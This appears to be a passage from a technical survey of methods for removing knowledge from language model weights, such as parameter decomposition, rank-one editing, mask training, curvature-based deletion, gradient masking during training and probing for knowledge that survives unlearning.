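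Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness than the current level is achievable, though they don't want complete robustness. They call their optimizer relatively primitive and expect better search methods and better ways of setting the masks to help. A stronger search during training would require more compute, since each additional step takes another pass through the model, and they expect deeper models to need more steps.

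*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) also uses the any-combination requirement, treating it as a formal definition of editability. Under this definition, an unimportant piece can be edited if the model keeps its performance under every permitted combination of masks. The paper describes VPD as the state of the art and proposes a more scalable decomposition grounded in the model's activations.

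## From unneeded on one prompt to removed for good

A removal test does not change the model. Its masks last for one run and can differ at every token position, so a piece may be gone at one word and back at the next. A permanent edit changes the weights themselves. To delete a piece, one subtracts it from its matrix:

W_new = W − U_cV_cᵀ

The model then uses W_new at every position of every prompt, which is equivalent to setting the piece's mask to 0 everywhere. Under the definition of causal importance, the mask can be 0 only at positions where the piece's importance is 0.

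A piece counts as live only if it matters somewhere, so no live piece is unneeded on every prompt. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, one could remove about 98 percent of the live pieces at an average position, but deleting any one of them for good will probably change some output. Someone who wants to remove knowledge intends such a change. The edit succeeds if it changes the output only on texts that use the knowledge, and if the knowledge is really gone.

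### Erasing biology

Bushnaq and colleagues describe such an edit as a thought experiment. Suppose we want to erase some of a model's knowledge about biology. We look for pieces that are important in biology contexts but not in others, and mask them in the same way on all texts. Ideally, the model would then behave as before on every input where those pieces were unimportant. The argument has two premises:

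1. On any prompt that isn't about biology, the chosen pieces all have an importance of 0.
2. Removing pieces with an importance of 0, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.

If both hold, the deletion spares every prompt that isn't about biology.

A biology prompt also relies on general-purpose pieces, so the pieces chosen for removal should be only those that nothing else needs. One piece of the last layer's attention output matrix appears to be general-purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the model closes the angle bracket in "< u , v >". When they ablated the other pieces of that matrix that took part, the probability of ">" fell only from 0.547 to 0.498, but ablating this one piece essentially destroyed the prediction. They think its main role is to set the typical size of the activations, not to carry information about brackets. It would probably be important in biology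 texts too, so a rule based only on those texts would select it for removal.

The premise that the chosen pieces are unimportant elsewhere relies on the causal importance network's predictions, which can be wrong, and on the texts that someone has checked. If a piece matters at one non-biology position in 10,000, a check of 1,000 such positions has about a 90 percent chance of missing it.

The long adversarial searches showed that the premise about combinations is not strictly true. Bushnaq and colleagues expect this to matter little for an edit like the biology one, because pieces chosen by subject are very unlikely to exploit the noise in some unrelated text. A systematic fault in the decomposition is more dangerous, because an ordinary choice of pieces could then change the output on many texts unrelated to biology.

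Testing the edit directly avoids some of this uncertainty. A permanent deletion is a single combination of masks, so researchers can run the edited model on a large amount of general text and measure its KL divergence from the original, without using the predicted importances. They still can't rule out rare damage. If they found none at 100,000 independent positions, it could still affect up to about 3 positions in 100,000, at 95 percent confidence. Positions in the same text are not independent, so the true limit is higher, and it applies only to text similar to what they tested.

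### Why the knowledge may remain

A deletion that spares all other prompts may still fail to remove the biology knowledge. A piece may have an importance of 1 only because the tests could also remove its copy, as in the backup pair described earlier. Deleting that piece alone then changes nothing, because the copy remains.

The selection rule makes this failure likely wherever such copies exist, because it selects pieces that are important in biology contexts and the copy is not important there. One remedy would be to estimate the importances again after the deletion. The copy's importance should rise, because the model would need the copy once the main piece was gone. Someone could then delete the copy and repeat the procedure until the model stopped producing the knowledge. But the causal importance network was trained on a model that had all its pieces, so it would probably need more training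 on the edited model.

The edited model's output on biology prompts is a more direct check. Bushnaq and colleagues did a similar check with the bracket prompt, ablating two pieces from the original model, one in the MLP down-projection of the third layer and one in that of the fourth. The last column below converts their probabilities into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which independent effects add up.

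| Pieces ablated | Probability of ">" | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.547 | 0 |
| One of the two | 0.158 | −1.86 |
| The other | 0.243 | −1.32 |
| Both | 0.046 | −3.22 |

The separate changes add up to −3.19, almost exactly the joint effect. If either piece had been a backup for the other, removing both would have done far more damage than that sum. So on this prompt, the pieces rated important were ones the model needed. The model moved the lost probability to other delimiters, such as a round closing bracket. It still predicted that something should close, but it had lost much of its ability to choose the right kind of bracket.

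### Rewriting one piece

The first permanent edit that Bushnaq and colleagues report was meant to make the model complete every text emoticon as a surprised face, rather than to delete something. The model would do this by predicting "o" after the eyes. Characters used as eyes, such as ":" and "=", have many other uses, so the edit had to distinguish emoticons from ordinary punctuation.

They found six pieces in the third layer's MLP down-projection that respond to the first character of an emoticon and barely respond elsewhere, even to the same characters. They chose one of the six and replaced its write vector:

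W_new = W − (U_c + α u_o/‖u_o‖) V_cᵀ

Here u_o is the direction that raises the score of the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting U_cV_cᵀ deletes the old piece. The other term adds a new piece that has the same read direction but writes along u_o. That term has a minus sign because the read direction's dot product with the activations is negative on emoticons, and the two negatives cancel.

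The edit raised the probability of "o" as intended. To measure unwanted changes, the researchers averaged the KL divergence from the original model over two sets of tokens. The surrounding measure covers the 20 tokens on either side of each place where the piece is important. The global measure covers tokens throughout the dataset where the piece is not important. An edit that disrupts ordinary text near emoticons would raise the surrounding measure, and one that responds to colons everywhere would raise the global measure.

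They compared the edit with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune a model by training a low-rank matrix and adding it to the existing weights. The LoRAs changed the same matrix as the edit, and training rewarded them for predicting "o" and penalized changes to the surrounding tokens. With 10 training examples, LoRA did better than the manual edit on the surrounding measure and worse on the global one. With 947 examples, it did better on both.

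The comparison favours LoRA in one respect, because the decomposition supplied LoRA's training examples by identifying places where the chosen piece was important. Otherwise, someone would have had to find and label emoticons another way. But the manual edit needed no training only because the decomposition had already taken 400,000 training steps. Goodfire calls the edit a "precise and predictable change", which seems fair for a proof of concept, but conventional training did better once it had enough examples.

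Bushnaq and colleagues also say that the example is "cherry picked". They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them. Most knowledge may be less neatly separated. They used the first interpretable edit they tried. They suspect that part of the unwanted change arises in the layer between the edited matrix and the output, and suggest choosing a write direction that this layer ignores, or training a LoRA that can use only the read or write directions of selected pieces.

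The edit is also limited as evidence about removal because it left the five other emoticon pieces in place, and they presumably still contribute to ordinary emoticons. A strong new signal toward "o" can outweigh their contributions. Deleting the one piece instead would have left the other five to determine the output, which might have changed little.

### Suppressing German with one number

In an exploratory follow-up on the same model and decomposition, a researcher tried to destroy the model's ability to predict German text while preserving its ability to predict English. The edit only rescales pieces, leaving their read and write directions unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts the factor that multiplies a piece, starting from 1, and can move it outside the range of 0 to 1 used in removal tests.

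The first version adjusted 16 pieces related to German. With little German training text, it damaged English less than LoRA did, but LoRA became the less damaging method as the amount of text grew. It also badly damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian, as LoRA often did. This may be because most of the 16 pieces relate to foreign languages in general, according to their automatically generated labels. Only one label, for a piece in the last layer's value matrix, mentioned German alone.

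Rescaling that single piece worked better. The aim was to raise the prediction error on German to about 10.8, the error of a model that gives every token the same probability, while raising the error on English by less than 0.1. Training the single factor needed about 4 tokens of German text to achieve this. LoRAs in all 24 matrices, which had about 55,000 trainable numbers in their smallest version, needed 32. Rescaling the piece barely affected French and Spanish, although the training did not protect them. It did damage Italian, and the texts on which the piece was active suggested that it also responds to Italian, contrary to its label.

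The small number of German tokens is a little misleading, because the decomposition had already learned from German text and someone had used the labels to choose the piece. The side effects, including the unexpected damage to Italian, are more informative. They matched what the piece appeared to do, so the decomposition had captured something real about how the model handles languages.

The best fine-tuning solutions, however, multiplied the piece by a negative factor, which reverses its contribution, rather than by 0, which would delete it. As a result, the piece now counteracts the model's German predictions. The model's other knowledge of German is still in the weights, and anyone with access to them could restore the original behaviour by changing one number back.

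### Decomposing a model on two sentences

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to find only the pieces the model uses on the prompts they care about. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs did this with GPT-2 small and two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active pieces in total. Two in the first layer's MLP were active only for Bryant, one at "obe" and one at the surname. Another was active only at "Woods".

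They then suppressed these directions permanently in the original model. If û and v̂ are a piece's write and read vectors scaled to length 1, the edit for one piece is:

W_new = W − (ûᵀWv̂) ûv̂ᵀ

The number ûᵀWv̂ measures how strongly the whole matrix W turns the direction v̂ into the direction û, and the edit sets it to zero. The edit isn't quite the same as deleting the piece, because it also removes anything other pieces contribute to the same connection.

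Suppressing the Woods direction made "golf" much less likely. For Bryant, the effect was largest when Christensen and Riggs suppressed a direction at both his first and last names, probably because "Kobe" alone suggests basketball. The edits affected the two facts separately and left unrelated examples largely unchanged. Christensen and Riggs also checked the suppression on 100 synthetic facts. They call their evaluation qualitative and specific to the task.

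The knowledge was still partly available. When Christensen and Riggs gave the edited model a prompt about the most famous athlete in golf, it answered "Tiger Woods". Language models often store an association separately in each direction, and this edit had suppressed only the one from athlete to sport. They also cite research that found a fact can be edited in a place where the network doesn't store it. So an edit that stops a model from completing a sentence may not have removed the stored fact.

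### Why a few prompts are not enough

A more basic problem with training a decomposition only on chosen prompts is that they may not determine a piece's read direction. The small matrix used earlier, with the rows (3, −2) and (1, 4), stores fact 1 for the input (1, 0) and fact 2 for the input (0, 1). Suppose the decomposition sees only prompts that produce (1, 0), where the correct output is (3, 1). A piece with the write direction (3, 1) reproduces this output with either (1, 0) or (1, 2) as its read direction, because the input's second entry is always 0. The rest of the matrix goes into the remainder.

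The choice of piece matters when someone deletes it. On the input (0, 1), the original matrix gives (−2, 4). Deleting the piece that reads (1, 0) doesn't change this output. Deleting the piece that reads (1, 2) subtracts 2 × (3, 1) and turns it into (−8, 2), which ruins fact 2. The two pieces can't be told apart on the chosen prompts, so those prompts don't determine how a deletion affects other prompts.

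Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, deal with this by training on general text as well. Their method, targeted parameter decomposition, treats the two kinds of text differently:

- On the chosen text, an adversary can remove the remainder Δ to any degree, along with the unimportant pieces. The important pieces therefore have to produce the output themselves.
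- On general text, Δ always stays whole, and only the pieces get random masks.

The importance penalty applies to both. In the example, the piece that reads (1, 2) would disturb the output on general text whenever its mask fell below 1. Training could prevent this by marking the piece as important on that text, which adds to the penalty, or by turning its read direction toward (1, 0), which does not. Anything needed only for general text moves into Δ, where no penalty applies.

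This training also resembles a permanent deletion more closely than VPD's does. If the remainder Δ and all the other pieces are left whole, setting one piece's mask to 0 gives exactly W − U_cV_cᵀ, the weights with that piece deleted. VPD typically shrinks thousands of pieces and the remainder at once, which disrupts the model more but is unlike any edit someone would make.

### Deleting the chosen pieces

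Vigouroux and Sharkey tested deletion on a 12-layer transformer with 85 million weights outside its token tables. They used the Python prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with the usual abbreviations "np" and "pd". The decomposition produced 248 pieces. Some mattered for both prompts, including a few that the model often needs on general text, such as pieces active at the start of every line. Others mattered for only one prompt and were highly specific to it.

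Deleting the specific pieces completely suppressed the "np" or "pd" completion. On other text, the KL divergence stayed below 0.01, about the same as when a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.85. The researchers also decomposed the model using only the two prompts and no Δ. That decomposition reproduced the completions, but deleting any of its pieces severely damaged the model's predictions on other text. This is good evidence that the problem with chosen prompts is real and that training on general text largely solves it.

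The result also shows that no backup copy was working on these two prompts, since a working copy would have let the model still produce the completion. The deletion test measured only the effect on those prompts and the side effects on general text, so it doesn't show that the model has lost the association between the library and its abbreviation in other settings, such as recognizing later in a program that "np" refers to numpy.

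In another test, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the write directions of a numpy piece and a pandas piece, scaled to match how strongly each responds. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in ordinary code. On most tokens of general text, the divergence stayed below 0.1, even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. They tried only two pairs of pieces, both picked in advance, so they did not get this result by trying many swaps and reporting the best.

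Vigouroux and Sharkey also applied the method to a broader subject, CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. They used the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, and found 1,638 pieces using about 7 percent of the computation of the full decomposition. A model built from these pieces alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but collapsed on every other language they tried.

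Many of the 1,638 pieces are also used on other text, so the researchers could not delete them all. They made a shortlist of pieces that were often active on CSS but rarely on general text, and inspected it by hand. One piece helped predict units such as "px" after numbers. Another was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Deleting such pieces one at a time made the model worse at CSS and left its performance on other languages unchanged.

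This is the closest published experiment to the biology example, and it removed only parts of the skill. The more a subject depends on general-purpose pieces, the less of it someone can delete without damage elsewhere. Vigouroux and Sharkey call the numpy and pandas completions a relatively easy target because they are short memorized sequences. They expect removing factual knowledge about the world to take more work. Nobody appears to have used parameter decomposition to delete a whole body of such knowledge from a language model.

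### Looking for hidden copies

Vigouroux and Sharkey also examined whether their decompositions miss backup copies. A copy that isn't needed to reproduce the output can end up in Δ, for example when either of two mechanisms alone can saturate the same softmax. They warn that this could compromise unlearning, where the aim is to erase every copy of a fact.

Their test deletes each piece once from the full model and once from a reduced model that contains only the important pieces. If a copy of the piece is hidden in Δ or among the unimportant pieces, it can compensate in the full model but not in the reduced one. The researchers flagged a piece when deleting it raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one.

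They checked the test on a small transformer built with a known duplicate. The transformer had to copy a number, and during training they randomly switched off one or the other of its two attention layers, so each layer learned to do the copying alone. The decomposition missed many of the attention pieces, and the test flagged the ones whose copies were hidden. The test gave preliminary evidence of some hidden copies for CSS, but no sign of any for numpy and pandas.

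That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the test applies only to the small fraction of pieces whose deletion leaves the full model almost unharmed. On the numpy prompt, many deletions harmed the full model more than the reduced one, and in those cases the comparison is not reliable evidence about copies. For these prompts, the loss of the completions after the deletion is better evidence.

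### Computing a concept's share of the weights

Another approach calculates the part to delete instead of searching for it. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, start from labelled data that someone has divided into inputs about a target concept and inputs about everything else. In each layer, they look for a matrix W⁺ that reproduces the layer's output on the target inputs and gives zero on the rest. Subtracting W⁺ from W would then remove the layer's response to the concept and leave its response to other inputs alone. Their formula is:

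W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)⁻¹

Each Σ is the sum of xxᵀ over the layer's input vectors x, and it summarizes which directions those inputs occupy. Σ⁺ covers the target and Σ⁻ covers everything else. Both can be calculated in one pass through the data. If Σ⁺ + Σ⁻ has no inverse, a standard substitute for the inverse is used. When there are several concepts, each has its own W⁺, and these add up to W if the inverse exists.

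When the target inputs occupy directions that no combination of other inputs reaches, the formula separates them perfectly. Otherwise, it divides the weights in proportion to how much each group contributes to the sum. Suppose the other inputs contribute nine times as much as the target inputs along a shared direction. The formula assigns a tenth of the weights along that direction to the target. Deleting that tenth weakens the response to the target inputs by only a tenth, and weakens the response to the other inputs by the same fraction. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a soft filter. Their edit has a strength setting, and raising it weakens both responses further.

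Deleting one class's share from a ten-class image classifier sharply lowered accuracy on that class and left accuracy on the others stable. Kwon and colleagues report that the method also works for classifiers with up to 1,000 classes and for language models with billions of parameters.

Unlike parameter decomposition, this method is designed for permanent deletion, and its calculation includes the requirement to leave other inputs unaffected. It doesn't need to predict importances, but someone must name the concept in advance and supply data for everything worth keeping. It also treats each layer separately and considers only that layer's response, so the formula doesn't show whether other layers can make up for the deletion.

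### Larger models

It is uncertain whether VPD's pieces would support such edits in larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* compares VPD with a method that ties each piece to a feature of the model's activations and trains it to match the output of its own matrix as well as the model's final output. The comparison covers one matrix in each of three models, the largest of which is Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters.

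One of the tests measures whether a piece has a recognizable function. A language model is shown four texts on which the piece is active and one that belongs to another piece, and must pick the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20 percent of the time. For a matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, the judging model was right 62 percent of the time with the new method's pieces and 20 percent with VPD's. By this measure, VPD's pieces were no more interpretable than random groups of texts, and someone editing the model would have no basis for choosing which to delete.

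This comparison may understate what VPD can do, because the developers of a competing method ran it and VPD usually needs careful tuning for each new model. The new method also has a drawback for anyone who wants to delete several pieces at once, because its training never tests whether the output is preserved when unneeded pieces are removed in arbitrary combinations. Its developers left out VPD's ablation losses after finding that these had mixed or negative effects. They do report that the new method's pieces allow localized edits.

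## Other ways to remove knowledge from weights

Researchers were removing knowledge from language models before anyone had applied parameter decomposition to one, and most of their methods don't use it. Any method for removing knowledge has to choose which weights to change, check that performance on unrelated prompts hasn't suffered, and check that the knowledge is gone. The methods below choose weights in very different ways, but most check for removal mainly by looking at the model's output.

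### Finding a fact and overwriting it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (rank-one model editing). ROME treats the down-projection matrix of an MLP as a lookup table, with the matrix's input as the key and its output as the value. It adds a rank-one matrix to the original so that, for example, the key for the Eiffel Tower produces a value for Rome instead of Paris. MEMIT, from the same group, spreads thousands of such changes over several layers.

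Meng and colleagues located facts by causal tracing. They ran the model on a prompt normally and stored the activations, then ran it again with noise added to the input so that it no longer gave the right answer. In a further run, they kept the noise but restored one stored activation. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the more that activation mattered. Ablation instead removes part of a working model. In the backup pair described earlier, restoring either piece would bring back the full output, so causal tracing would find both, while removing them one at a time finds neither.

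Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the location of a fact did not predict where editing works best, and that edits elsewhere in the network could work better. Researchers had often taken a successful edit as confirmation that they had found where the model stores a fact. The paper points out that a successful edit doesn't show that the chosen place was necessary or the best option, or that edits succeed in proportion to how strongly a fact is localized.

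The same caution applies to the emoticon edit. Location should matter more for deletion, since subtracting a component that doesn't store the fact leaves the fact in the model.

### A method from 2026

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, still use causal tracing to choose layers. They trace attention and MLPs separately because they think MLPs store knowledge and attention mainly gathers context. A sliding window then selects the layers to change, and training adjusts only the down-projection matrix in each. One loss term pushes the model's hidden states (the activation vectors passed between layers) away from their original values on texts that contain the target knowledge, and a second limits how far they move.

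To protect other knowledge, Fang and colleagues restrict what each training step can change. If *x* is an input that the matrix receives on a text worth keeping, a change ΔW does no harm there as long as

ΔW *x* = 0

This method also uses a read direction perpendicular to the inputs from the texts worth keeping. Suppose those inputs all lie along (1, 0). If a training step would make a change with the read direction (1, 2), the method reduces that direction to (0, 2). Real texts use nearly every direction at least slightly, so applying this rule strictly would allow very little change. Fang and colleagues therefore use a threshold that tolerates small disturbances.

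They report near-complete removal on two benchmarks, with a loss of general ability of 3.1 percent on MUSE, which uses news and books, and 1.7 percent on WMDP, which uses questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Their removal score is a harmonic mean of several measures, so a poor result on any one of them lowers it. The losses in general ability are measured with benchmark scores, so they can't be compared with the KL divergences reported for deleted subcomponents. Benchmark scores are also a coarser check than KL divergence, because a model's answers can stay correct while its probabilities shift.

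KUDA changes the same layers for every fact, and *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about fictitious authors and another copy on the same data with 5 percent of the facts left out. Given the preceding words of each answer, the second copy predicted 61 percent of the tokens in answers it had never seen, presumably because grammar and context often determine the next word. When the researchers replaced its hidden state at one layer with the first copy's, it predicted all the tokens in those answers.

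A replacement at the last layer would almost guarantee this, since only the conversion to probabilities remains. The earliest layer at which a replacement works is more informative, and it varied widely between inputs. Kim and colleagues therefore remove each answer at its own layer. They check the removal with a statistical test that compares the edited model with one that never saw the facts, where a higher p-value means that the two are harder to tell apart. With a tenth of the facts to forget, their method scored 0.72 on the 8-billion-parameter model, and the best single-layer method scored 0.16. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the single-layer method scored higher, with 0.37 against 0.16 for theirs.

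*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calculates an edit to a weight matrix in one step, without training. It redirects the unwanted inputs to a neutral value, such as the one for the end of a text, and uses 100,000 samples of general knowledge to help preserve other outputs. It also makes the matrix's new output on the unwanted inputs perpendicular to the old one. It does this by removing the old output's direction from all of the matrix's outputs, which can affect other facts.

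In the earlier matrix with two facts, fact 1 writes (3, 1) and fact 2 writes (−2, 4), with perpendicular read directions. Deleting the piece for fact 1 leaves fact 2's output unchanged. But if the matrix can no longer write along (3, 1), the closest it can get to (−2, 4) is (−1.4, 4.2). A real matrix writes in thousands of dimensions, so losing a few directions should matter much less. Lin and colleagues recommend this version of their method only for small numbers of facts.

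### Training a mask to suppress chosen facts

A different approach adds nothing to the weights and searches for a set of them to delete. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, trained a mask that keeps or deletes each individual weight in the upper half of GPT-2's layers. They used small sets of 11 to 40 facts, such as "A house is a building". Training combined four aims:

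- On the chosen facts, the remaining model should give every token the same probability.
- On other facts, its predictions should match the original model's.
- On ordinary text, they should also match.
- The mask should delete as few weights as possible.

The table gives results for GPT-2 small, averaged over seven sets of facts. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is, so higher values mean worse predictions. The percentages refer to the weights the mask could delete.

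| What the researchers deleted | Chosen facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (original perplexity) | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| 1.4 percent of weights, chosen by the mask | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| 1.4 percent of weights, at random | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| 4.7 percent, as whole neurons chosen by the mask | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |

Deleting whole neurons damaged other facts as well, which fits the earlier argument that neurons mix unrelated functions.

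When Bayazit and colleagues left out the requirement to preserve other facts, the resulting mask raised perplexity on those facts by about 1,700 but on ordinary text by only 0.2. The mask had suppressed facts in the same format in general, which a check on ordinary text alone would have missed. Someone who deletes biology pieces should therefore test closely related knowledge separately, because it makes up too little of ordinary text to affect the average.

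The evidence that the chosen facts are gone is weaker. The edited model's perplexity reached only about 750, while a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257. The right answer fell from roughly 45th place among the candidate tokens to about 370th, which is still in the top one percent. However, the suppression carried over to 20 other wordings of each fact.

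In another test, Bayazit and colleagues deleted the weights behind the facts needed for 363 multiple-choice questions, then fine-tuned the model on other questions of the same kind. When they trained only the output layer, accuracy on the 363 questions was 14.4 points lower than for an intact model trained the same way. When they trained all the weights, it was 3.6 points lower, or about 13 questions. Either fine-tuning restored much of the knowledge, or the deletion had never removed it.

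The masks also depended heavily on the random starting values. Two masks for the same facts shared only 3 to 4 percent of their deleted weights. On three of the fact sets, deleting the weights chosen by a single mask raised perplexity on the chosen facts by 379, while deleting those chosen by any of three masks raised it by 1,984. Each mask had therefore left behind weights that still supported the answer. The larger deletion also damaged other facts more, raising their perplexity by 45.

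The search resembles an adversarial ablation aimed at particular facts. Many combinations of weights can break a prediction when deleted, so an optimizer can succeed without finding the weights that store the fact. Bayazit and colleagues argue that their subnetworks are not arbitrary, because deleting a few more weights did not bring the facts back. That makes a fluke unlikely, but it doesn't show that the model stored the facts in the deleted weights.

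### Deleting what few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) try to stop a model from reciting its training text word for word. They split a weight matrix into rank-one pieces and delete the ones that matter least on average, without specifying which facts to remove.

The method ranks pieces by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's prediction error bends upward as the weights move in some direction. Merullo and colleagues estimate it from about 20 million tokens of text. For each matrix, they find a set of perpendicular read directions *v*, each with a number μ for how strongly the activations use it, and a set of perpendicular write directions *u*, each with a number λ for how strongly the error responds to it. The matrix is then an exact sum over all pairs:

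W = Σ (u_iᵀ W v_j) u_i v_jᵀ

The estimated curvature of each pair is λ_i × μ_j. Merullo and colleagues keep pairs in descending order of curvature until the kept pairs account for a set share of the total, and delete the rest.

Taken alone, a memorized passage has high curvature, since a small change to the weights can stop the model from reciting it correctly. But different passages depend on different directions in the weights, so the curvature along each of these directions is low when averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts share keep a high average. As noted earlier, an average importance score hides large but rare effects, and the researchers use that property to find memorized text.

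They edited three layers of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and compared the result with two other edits of the same model. One deleted the smallest components of the singular value decomposition. The other used BalancedSubnet, an existing method that trains a mask on labelled memorized passages, much as Bayazit and colleagues train one on facts. The first two columns show how often the model recited a passage exactly.

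| Edit | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity on general text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.9 percent | 99.9 percent | 19.04 |
| Low-curvature pieces deleted | 3.4 percent | 16.1 percent | 22.84 |
| Small singular pieces deleted | 3.0 percent | 17.5 percent | 22.49 |
| Trained mask | 6.0 percent | 60.0 percent | 23.59 |

The quotations are a better test of whether an edit generalizes, because the mask's training did not target them. The mask mostly suppressed passages like those it was trained on. With the mask applied, the model also often produced nonsense on memorized text, so an observer could tell that something had been removed. The curvature method's advantage over the simpler singular value method is small on this model but larger on a model with 1 billion parameters, where 27.7 percent of the quotations remained after the curvature edit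 and 39.6 percent after the singular value edit.

The edit affected the model's other abilities unevenly. The edited model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 percent on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74 to 86 percent on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66 to 74 percent on mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent.

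This supports the idea that rarely used knowledge is stored in weights that the model doesn't need for most text. It also shows why one can't delete pieces just because they are unimportant on average, since they hold much of what the model knows about uncommon things. The method can't target a chosen subject, whereas Kwon and colleagues can target a concept because they start from labelled examples.

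### Reserving weights for a subject during training

All of these methods search for knowledge after training has spread it through the weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead decide in advance where it should go, using a method they call selective gradient masking. They tested it by training a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and trying to make its knowledge of biology removable.

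In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Training then treated the articles in three ways:

- On articles labelled as biology, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights learn from it.
- On a tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights are zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On the remaining articles, training proceeds as usual.

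At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

Labels are never perfect. An article about medicine, for example, may contain a lot of biology. Shilov and colleagues studied this problem in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is less than one percent of the amount left unlabelled. Once the reserved weights handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too. The leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest one tested had only 64 million parameters.

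For the biology experiment, they expressed each loss of ability as a share of training compute. A 38 percent penalty means an ordinary model would reach the same prediction error with 38 percent less compute. They compared their method with leaving articles out of the training data, either only those on biology or also those on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

| Subject of the test articles | Selective gradient masking | Biology left out | Biology and related subjects left out |
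| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 99 percent | 95 percent | 96 percent |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 38 percent | 7 percent | 67 percent |
| General knowledge | 5 percent | −10 percent | −15 percent |

The negative values arise because the researchers kept the total amount of training fixed, so the filtered models were trained on a larger amount of general text. Masking removed the most biology, but it also reduced general knowledge slightly (the paper also gives this reduction as 6 percent) and knowledge of neighbouring sciences considerably.

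Shilov and colleagues checked more thoroughly than most that the knowledge was gone. Before measuring the error on biology, they adjusted the model's output scores to rule out a high error that came only from extremely low probabilities for a few words. They also fine-tuned the edited model on biology and counted the steps until it matched a model that had learned biology normally. The edited model needed 350 steps, the same as a model that had never seen articles on biology or the related subjects. A model that had missed only the biology articles needed 325. A model edited with RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model so that its hidden states on the unwanted subject move toward a random direction, needed 50.

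Two further results weaken the case slightly. At the start of fine-tuning, the model regained its ability in biology faster than a filtered model with the same general ability, so part of the removal may have been superficial. The model was also poor at biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85 percent on the subject. Looser masking lowered the penalty to 30 percent before the deletion and gave 88 percent after it. Having a capable model as well as a safe copy would therefore mean accepting a less complete removal.

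The method confines most of what the model learns about a subject to known weights. This reduces the risk of backup copies elsewhere, which are a serious problem for deletions based on causal importance. But developers have to choose the subject before training, so they can't use the method on a model that already exists.

### Answers that remain in the hidden states

RMU's quick reversal suggests that a model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) looked for that information directly in models that had gone through various unlearning methods. They trained a separate output matrix, or probe, on the hidden states of each layer, using 80 percent of the forgotten questions and answers, and tested it on the other 20 percent.

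The correct answer to one question, about the year a television presenter hosted a stag party, was 2005. After unlearning with three different methods, the model answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but a probe a few layers before the end recovered 2005 each time. On news articles, several methods reduced word-for-word recitation to nearly zero, yet probes still recovered a substantial amount of the text from several layers. RMU had looked robust in earlier work that tested hidden states with multiple-choice questions, but it leaked much more when the probe could generate free-form answers.

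Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a model's hidden state can still contain the information when its output is clean. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 2 and 0 give two tokens the same probabilities as logits of 7 and 5. If moving the hidden state in some direction shifts all the logits equally, that direction can carry any amount of information without affecting the output. The evidence that this happens in practice comes from the probes.

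A probe can learn facts as well as read them, which weakens that evidence. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each probe has about 131 million adjustable numbers. In the benchmark of fictitious authors, 400 questions concern 20 people, so the training questions may reveal something about the test questions. Kim and colleagues' model also scored 61 percent on facts it had never seen, so a model can score that high without the knowledge. Probing a model that never learned the facts would show how much of the score comes from the probe itself.

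In the relearning tests, 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forgotten news text raised one model's recitation score from 0.3 to 41.5, compared with 56.3 before unlearning. But two other models ended above 70, higher than the original model's score, so fine-tuning must have taught them some of the text anew.

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose training the model against the probes, so that its hidden states become harder to read. On the news text, this lowered the recitation score after relearning to 26.8. On the fictitious authors, their table gives a score of 13.0, down from 26.7 for the original model, where 0 would mean no correct answers. They nevertheless describe this result as perfect forgetting.

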